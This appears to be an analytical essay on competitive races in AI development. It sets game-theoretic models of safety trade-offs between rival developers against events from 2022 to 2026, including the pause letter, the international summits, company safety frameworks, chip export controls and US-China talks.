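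Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, *e* is 0.8, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and gets 0.6 on average. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so this raises its average payoff by about 0.008. The lower safety also adds a 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team wins, which reduces its average payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by lowering its safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

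As both teams cut their safety, winning becomes less attractive, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop when a further cut would cost as much as it gained. With *n* teams this happens at

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *s* is 0.625, so the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent and each team's average payoff is 0.375. They have given up more than a third of what they could have had, and each still wins exactly half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

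### Enmity, the number of teams and knowledge of rivals

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

In the model, more enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, if μ (the importance of skill) is 5 and *e* (the level of enmity) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

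The effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead but has to hurry if the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues warn that information increases the danger, and in their model teams are indeed safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But in three of the table's four rows, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

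### What higher stakes do in the model

Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, not a measure of hatred. The first gap combines the prize and the harm from losing, and the second depends on the loss all sides share in a disaster.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 to each team, losing is worth 2 and a disaster is worth 0. Then *e* is 0.8, as in the example above. If winning is worth 20 instead, *e* rises to 0.9 and the chance of disaster rises from 38 to 44 percent. If winning is still worth 10 but a disaster is worth −6, *e* falls to 0.5 and both teams choose total safety. This first model therefore fits both the escalation view and the restraint view, depending on which part of the stakes has grown.

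The model leaves out teams for whom defeat would be even worse than disaster, which would put *e* above 1. A more serious limitation for the restraint view is that nobody can decline to build, and some team always finishes. The model also assumes that any team can remove all the danger by going slowly enough. It therefore cannot represent an agreement not to build the technology, or a technology that is dangerous however carefully people build it. Models from 2025 and 2026 give the prize and the shared loss separate terms and examine more closely when one outweighs the other.

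Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model and let the damage from a disaster vary separately. They proved that as the average damage rises, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same. This supports the restraint view, though safety may not improve. They also point out that enmity can be high either because the competitors are old enemies or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would hurt. By their reasoning, even bitter rivals would not sacrifice much safety to build a slightly better fighter jet. A forecast of decisive AI could raise enmity between states that are on fairly good terms.

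### Luck and false alarms

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, using a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, to measure how reliably a small lead produces a win, not how much the winner gains. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 5 and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 50. When *m* is low, cutting corners does little to raise a state's chance of winning, so states take more care.

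Luck also changes the effect of information. In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, openness was safer because it kept weak states from taking risks based on a mistaken guess. They conclude that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous.

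Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to bring it about had he known that Germany would fail to build one. These examples show governments hurrying because they misjudged a rival. They provide less evidence about safety, which the model is meant to explain, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, not to test it.

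### When states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can delay using a technology until they understand it better. Each state gets 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster. Because *e* must be below 1, a disaster is always worse than losing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that the leaders of two rival states might each prefer a world run by the other to the annihilation of both countries.

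Waiting can then be rational. If two equally advanced states both wait for a perfectly safe version, each has an even chance of getting it first, so waiting costs each of them *e*/2 on average. Suppose a state could instead use a cautious early version now, with a 50 percent chance of settling the race and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The state is better off waiting if *e* is no more than 0.2, meaning that a disaster is at least five times as bad as losing. This assumes that the more powerful early versions are too risky to be tempting. In some cases, each state will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same, as in a coordination game.

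Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with *e* at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, both hold back, and they use only a weaker, safer version if they draw level. An advance that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the danger would no longer deter states from using the most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research is bad, because further improvements do reduce the danger and states with high enmity may be using the riskiest version anyway.

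Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and two who are level may both run fairly, but one who is far enough behind to need a shortcut and close enough for it to work may take it. In their model, when enmity is high, a capable state in this position takes more risks than it would if it caught up, and the leader may take more risks in response.

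Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, looked at whether the leader could get such a rival to promise not to pursue one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in exchange. The arrangement resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

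### Companies and talk of a race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied similar reasoning to companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They argued that a company will develop AI responsibly if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the company's competitor will be careful too. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it is careless and *d* if both are careless. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely with more trust, a larger benefit from shared care, less harm from being the only careful company, less profit from being the only careless one, and a worse result when both are careless.

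The last of these is close to the shared loss, but one careless company might be enough to cause a real catastrophe. If a disaster of size *L* follows whenever either company is careless, it lowers *b*, *c* and *d* together. This adds *p* × *L* to the case for being careful. The danger therefore gives a company more reason to be careful only if it thinks its competitor might be careful too. A company that is sure its competitor will be careless expects the disaster whatever it does, so even a very large danger gives it no extra reason for care.

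Companies may also give too little weight to the harm from a catastrophe. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so damage beyond that point may not affect its decisions, at least if it cares only about profit, though Askell and colleagues doubted that any company does. Drug companies compete to be first without abandoning safety, probably because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for failures. Askell and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, and weakest if progress came in sudden jumps, since a company might then win the race before anyone could punish it for neglecting safety.

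They did not predict a race to the bottom. Being first is not always an advantage in business, and the competition might go on indefinitely. Among other remedies, they recommended correcting false beliefs about the risks and about how far the companies' interests conflict.

Other writers worried about describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of this description as well as those of an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for alternatives that might encourage collaboration. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued more directly that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. It said that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from believing they were in a race, because that belief would lead all of them to deploy unsafe AI too soon. The models make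 this plausible, since in all of them behaviour depends on what competitors believe about each other, but none of them shows how much public rhetoric changes those beliefs.

### Grace's objection to the arms race model

On 22 December 2022 Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, disputed the assumption that rivals in AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, began with an ordinary arms race in which building costs 1 and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then added a 50 percent chance that if anyone builds, everyone loses 10 and nobody takes anything. The average results are:

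| Grace's "safety-or-suicide race" | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, so this is a coordination game. With the same payoffs, it remains one as long as the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent, it is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides build. Above 90 percent, neither side should build, whatever the other does.

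A 45 percent chance of disaster is far higher than most AI researchers expected. Grace reports that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. But in her example a disaster is only as bad as losing to the other side, and she says the numbers are invented. If a disaster has a payoff of -100 and everything else stays the same, the coordination game starts at about an 8 percent chance of disaster. Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the chance of a catastrophe and how much worse it would be than defeat, and people disagree enormously about both.

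Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which one side's safety work partly protects the other. In one case, the opponent puts everything into speed, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half of a side's safety work carries over to its opponent. The best response is to put everything into safety and let the opponent win. This is almost the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a loser's precautions have no effect. It isn't clear which is more realistic, because a competitor may ignore the research or be unable to use it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, found that when the loser's safety affects the outcome as well as the winner's, both sides put less effort into safety, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

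Grace also argued from history that people have slowed many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetic engineering of humans, often without a treaty. This is a fair answer to the claim that all progress is unstoppable, but a weaker one to the escalation view, because few of these technologies promised a country dominance over its rivals.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) repeats Grace's earlier point that people can race even when racing is not in their interest. It compares them to cities pulling wooden horses through their own gates because they fear their enemies will get one first.

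### What people believed at the end of 2022

Grace wrote her essay because many people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. In her experience, they preferred to look for ways to make a superintelligence safe, and treated attempts to delay one as hopeless or extreme. One reason she gives is that they expected a slowdown to mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so that China or a reckless competitor would win. They also thought worldwide coordination would be extremely difficult, and many feared making enemies of AI researchers, some of whom were their friends.

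The danger still seemed distant to many experts. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against media excitement about language models, citing a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every job by 2060.

Governments were already competing over AI hardware. In 2022 the United States began subsidising domestic chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act and tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which was investing heavily in its own chip industry. Stafford and colleagues say the United States limited these exports to keep the Chinese military from using the chips to develop new weapons. This reason reflects a fear of losing to a rival rather than a fear of a shared catastrophe.

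## 2023 and 2024: warnings of extinction, first agreements and faster competition

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. In Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark said that company leaders and researchers who used to think AGI was decades away now talked about two years, or one. Over the next two years, many of these people warned that AI could kill everyone while competing harder to build it.

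### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter published eight days after GPT-4 came out, asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Tegmark heads the institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, which described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". The signatories wanted a "public and verifiable" pause that included all the key actors, but they did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the laboratories would not stop, they wanted governments to make them.

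The pause would have required sacrifice from developers, and with working checks it would have reached the fourth step, a verified limit. No leading developer agreed to it. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun, because over the next six months companies released new models and investors invested heavily. Amazon alone promised up to $4 billion to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

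Companies were already rushing to release AI products before the letter. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot to get in first, a day before Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". He was talking about the search market, a commercial prize, and the launches would probably have happened whatever anyone believed about extinction.

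Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. He said he would still pause advanced AI if he could, but didn't think a pause was realistic. A player in a coordination game would behave this way if he preferred that everyone refrain but expected that nobody would, though someone who simply wanted to compete might say the same thing.

Tegmark compared the companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in fog, with a lot of money just past the edge. He said many of them expected AI to give them enough power to stop the rivals behind them. He had never expected an immediate pause, and mainly wanted people to feel safe talking about slowing down. The letter did fairly well by that standard. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with making it normal to express deep fears of AI, and notes that the White House then got technology companies to make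 voluntary safety commitments. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, thought those commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

Critics thought a pause could make things worse. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the debate, describes two of their arguments. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies might make one large jump when it ended, which seems more dangerous than gradual progress. And if only America paused, China would catch up. Tegmark replied that lobbyists exaggerated the China problem to block regulation. He thought the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to hold Chinese companies back, because it was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow the party.

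### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the heads of three competing companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors at Chinese universities also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built an atomic bomb.

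The statement names the shared loss plainly, but it belongs on the first step because signing it committed nobody to anything. The signatories' motives are hard to infer from it. A chief executive who says his own product could cause extinction invites regulation, which suggests sincerity. But he also tells investors that the product will be extraordinarily powerful, and critics had already accused the pause letter's signatories of hype.

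Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, read the letter and the statement as signs that people were growing more worried about losing control of AI, which made a moratorium more plausible. They also cite a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But by their own reasoning, a moratorium becomes more plausible only if this fear grows relative to the expected advantage of winning the race, and the success of ChatGPT had raised that expectation too.

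### Bletchley

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risks. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Like the earlier statements, the declaration did not commit anyone to a limit.

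A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and the main Western developers said they would work together to test new models before and after release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do some of the tests.

Letting a government examine an unreleased model is an exchange of information, the second step, and a company that does so gives up some secrecy and perhaps some time. The companies were slow to make even this concession. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give the British institute early access had not yet done so.

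### The first company safety frameworks

The companies' most specific promises came from an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing organisation ARC Evals, now METR, developed in 2023. Under a responsible scaling policy, as defined in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would stop development until they improved. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would need security good enough to prevent the model's theft, and reliable ways to stop users getting that help. METR hoped the approach would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger, since development would stop only if tests found something alarming.

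Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It created a series of AI safety levels, loosely copied from the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own model of the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The process was:

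1. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and every three months.
2. The tests would give a warning somewhat before the model became dangerous, to leave a margin for error.
3. If a model came close to the next level and the protections for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

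OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which it rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act independently. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI later replaced the four ratings with two thresholds.

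METR suggested an escape clause for developers whose competitors rush ahead. A developer that thought others' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had tried everything else, could continue too if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that this was no longer safe. This follows the logic of a coordination game. Anthropic was stricter, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable to release its own. It said it took this position to avoid a "race to the bottom". But it did not promise restraint against every rival, and kept an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

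At Bletchley, Amodei said he hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies and governments would build on one another's policies. He called the policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. A commenter on the published speech objected that this approach still allowed a race to AGI.

These frameworks were voluntary rules, the third step. A pause under one would be costly restraint, but a conditional promise requires little sacrifice until the condition is met. Writing the policy took 10 to 20 percent of Amodei's time for three months. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to pause under its framework in 2023 or 2024, so those years provide no evidence of whether they would have.

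### The Seoul commitments and the departures from OpenAI

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit co-hosted by South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu and firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company set its own limit, and nobody could punish a company for exceeding it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, welcomed the promises but said that governments would have to add regulation.

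The Seoul commitments show that agreement could spread widely when it required little of the signatories. American and Chinese companies accepted the same voluntary rule at a time when their governments had agreed on almost nothing. In the announcement of the commitments, Meta's president of global affairs advertised the company's latest model and asked for "continued streamlining" of international initiatives.

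OpenAI's conduct that month was less reassuring. On 13 May it launched GPT-4o, the day before Google's developer conference. Within days Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They led a team that OpenAI had created in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly when AGI was close.

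In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. If the staff were right, this is close to what the escalation view predicts, since OpenAI had published its safety framework only five months before the launch. But the evidence comes mostly from unnamed employees and concerns one launch, of a model that OpenAI rated as medium risk. The pressure also came from a commercial rival, and there is little sign that beliefs about a decisive advantage contributed much to it.

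### California's attempt at a law

A law that bound competing companies at the same time could have removed one reason for cutting corners. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

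OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules because American competitiveness and national security were at stake. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He did not dismiss the danger, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest models even when used for harmless things, ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a "false sense of security". He also stressed that California was home to most of the world's leading AI companies and worried about holding back innovation. He was weighing shared risks against what was mostly an economic benefit to California.

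### Chip controls and China's response

The American government had meanwhile started to hold China back. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them. It said China was using such technology to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits.

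Sullivan's aim reflects the appeal of winning as well as the fear of losing. The first controls came almost two months before ChatGPT, so the excitement about chatbots cannot have caused them, though it may explain some of the later tightening.

As China adapted to American technology restrictions, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Chinese companies also released more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model software to work on it. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and by 0.012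 per American one.

This resembles a security dilemma, though the timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, because China was already promoting open-source software before the controls. If they did cause it, they also made future limits harder to verify, because a government can't easily track a model that anyone can download.

### Geneva and Lima

The chip controls came up again when the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November that their experts should discuss the risks. According to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two sides described their approaches to safety, and the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure",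 the Associated Press reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described "very limited consensus" and no agreement. The talks reached the second step, an exchange of information, though the two sides apparently shared little that either would have wanted to keep secret.

Six months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they also saw a need to develop military AI prudently. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. A nuclear war started by a machine's mistake would clearly be a disaster for both countries.

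It was also an easy promise. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI. He called the agreement a place to start and the first such statement by the two countries. But it did not require either country to change what it was doing or let the other check, which leaves it on the first step. It required even less than the 1963 hotline, which both sides at least had to install. Asked about chips in the same briefing, Sullivan said the United States would keep restricting the best ones "so that it is not used against us or our allies".

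### The case for a Manhattan Project

By then some influential Americans wanted more than export controls. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated from recent growth in computing power and improvements in training methods, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He argued that millions of copies could then do AI research and might produce superintelligence within about a year. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal the key discoveries. He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

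Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the safety team that OpenAI dissolved, wanted a large lead partly because he took loss of control seriously. He argued that a country two years ahead could spend some months making its AI safe, whereas one two months ahead would have to rush. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since a leader far in front has room to be careful. But the other side also sees the lead growing and has strong reason to try to close it. Aschenbrenner wanted a deal with China, but only once the United States was so clearly winning that China had no better option. Other writers later criticized both the forecast and the strategy.

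On 19 November, three days after the Lima meeting, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar case to Congress, which had created it to advise on China. Its first recommendation was to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, aimed at "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and priority for AI in defence supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power. His reason was the power to be gained, and the fear that China would gain it. Congress had not acted on the recommendation when Biden left office two months later.

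## January 2025 to June 2026: governments and companies speed up

On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the White House with an administration hostile to regulation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on reasoning tests. Over the next eighteen months governments and companies hurried, and several of them weakened their safety rules, as the escalation view predicts. It is hard to tell whether the new administration or the Chinese competition caused this, and whether belief in decisive AI played any part.

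### DeepSeek and the new administration

A week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared AI companies would need fewer chips. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Altman's statement is direct evidence that a rival's progress made a company hurry, though the two companies were competing for customers as well as to build AGI.

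R1 did not cause the change in American safety policy. In July 2024 the Republican platform had already promised to revoke a Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up to shrink the government, targeted all federal employees on probation for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, that meant dismissing most of the federal staff who worked on AI, including on its safety.

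Biden's officials feared China's progress enough to restrict its access to advanced chips, but they still wanted AI models tested for safety. Fear of losing to China therefore cannot by itself explain why American AI rules weakened in 2025. The Trump administration disliked regulation in general, and competition with China gave it another argument for loosening them.

### From Paris to the action plans

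At the third international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government objected that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The declaration was not binding, so refusing to sign it removed no safeguard. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, who attended, recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that China used the summit to introduce its own network of AI safety organisations.

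The Trump administration set out its strategy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It called for fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres. It also recommended research on making AI easier to understand and control, and government tests of the most capable models for national security risks.

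The prize in this plan is large, but closer to leadership of an industry than to sudden military supremacy. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that August that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong and that the leading models were performing at similar levels. Triolo, by contrast, thinks American officials believe that whichever country reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. He may be right about other officials, but if Sacks meant what he wrote, one of the main people shaping American policy wanted to win the race without expecting such an advantage.

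China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Jin and colleagues note that the Chinese plan promoted shared AI resources and open-source collaboration across borders. The plan set no limit on the capabilities of Chinese models. The proposed organisation also suited China's competitive interests, because hosting it in Shanghai would have given China influence over global rules.

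### The reversals on chip exports

The American government repeatedly changed how much computing power it would let China buy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. It let sales resume in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, but not its newest chips, in return for a 25 percent share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for chips of the H200's class. Officials would consider each application on its merits instead of refusing it by default, and a company could sell China no more than half as many of these chips as it sold in the United States.

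China then declined to buy the H200 chips. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Washington had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but no chips had arrived. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, attributes this to Communist Party restrictions on purchases. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China specialist Lizzi Lee describes an argument inside the Chinese government. The country's leading AI companies want the chips because they have no real domestic substitute for some work, but security officials worry about depending on American technology.

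The United States approved sales of the H200 to China, and China held them up. If both governments had expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years, the United States would probably have withheld the H200 as well as its newest chips, and China would have bought all the H200s it could get. The restraint view doesn't explain the episode either, since the United States asked for no limit on Chinese AI in return.

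Ordinary commerce and trade bargaining explain more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export controls deprived American companies of a huge market and pushed China to develop its own chips. China also had leverage in the trade dispute through its control of rare earths, which American factories need. It suspended its export controls on these minerals until November 2026 as part of a wider truce.

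### What the Beijing summit produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the meeting.

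Trump and Xi's talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that, when asked which guardrails they had discussed, Trump replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". He also said they had discussed Nvidia's H200 chip, while his trade representative said there had been no talks on chip export controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm sales but does not mention AI.

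The two governments were still arguing over AI. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House had accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an "industrial" scale, and that Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI company with Chinese founders. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September, after another summit, the White House promised a first meeting by November.

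Still, the two governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI since Geneva in May 2024. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, and Lee thinks this partly drove the push to resume talks. She writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would develop such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

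That reflects fear of falling behind as much as fear of a shared catastrophe. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups fits the restraint view better, because their attacks could hurt either country. The restrictions would fall mainly on others, as they do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Does Beijing believe in a decisive prize?

States will race to build AGI only if their governments believe it is worth racing for, and there is little evidence that China's leaders do. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards practical applications. The "AI Plus" policy of that August set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. Triolo writes that the companies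 developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. He thinks officials in Beijing know about the American belief in a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies.

China's choices about chips and models support the same conclusion. A government that expected AGI to decide the race by 2028 would be unlikely to turn away H200s to help its own chip industry, or to encourage companies to publish models that Americans can download. Neither choice is conclusive. If Chinese leaders expect a longer race, independence from American suppliers may be worth a few years of slower progress. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models, such as attracting developers.

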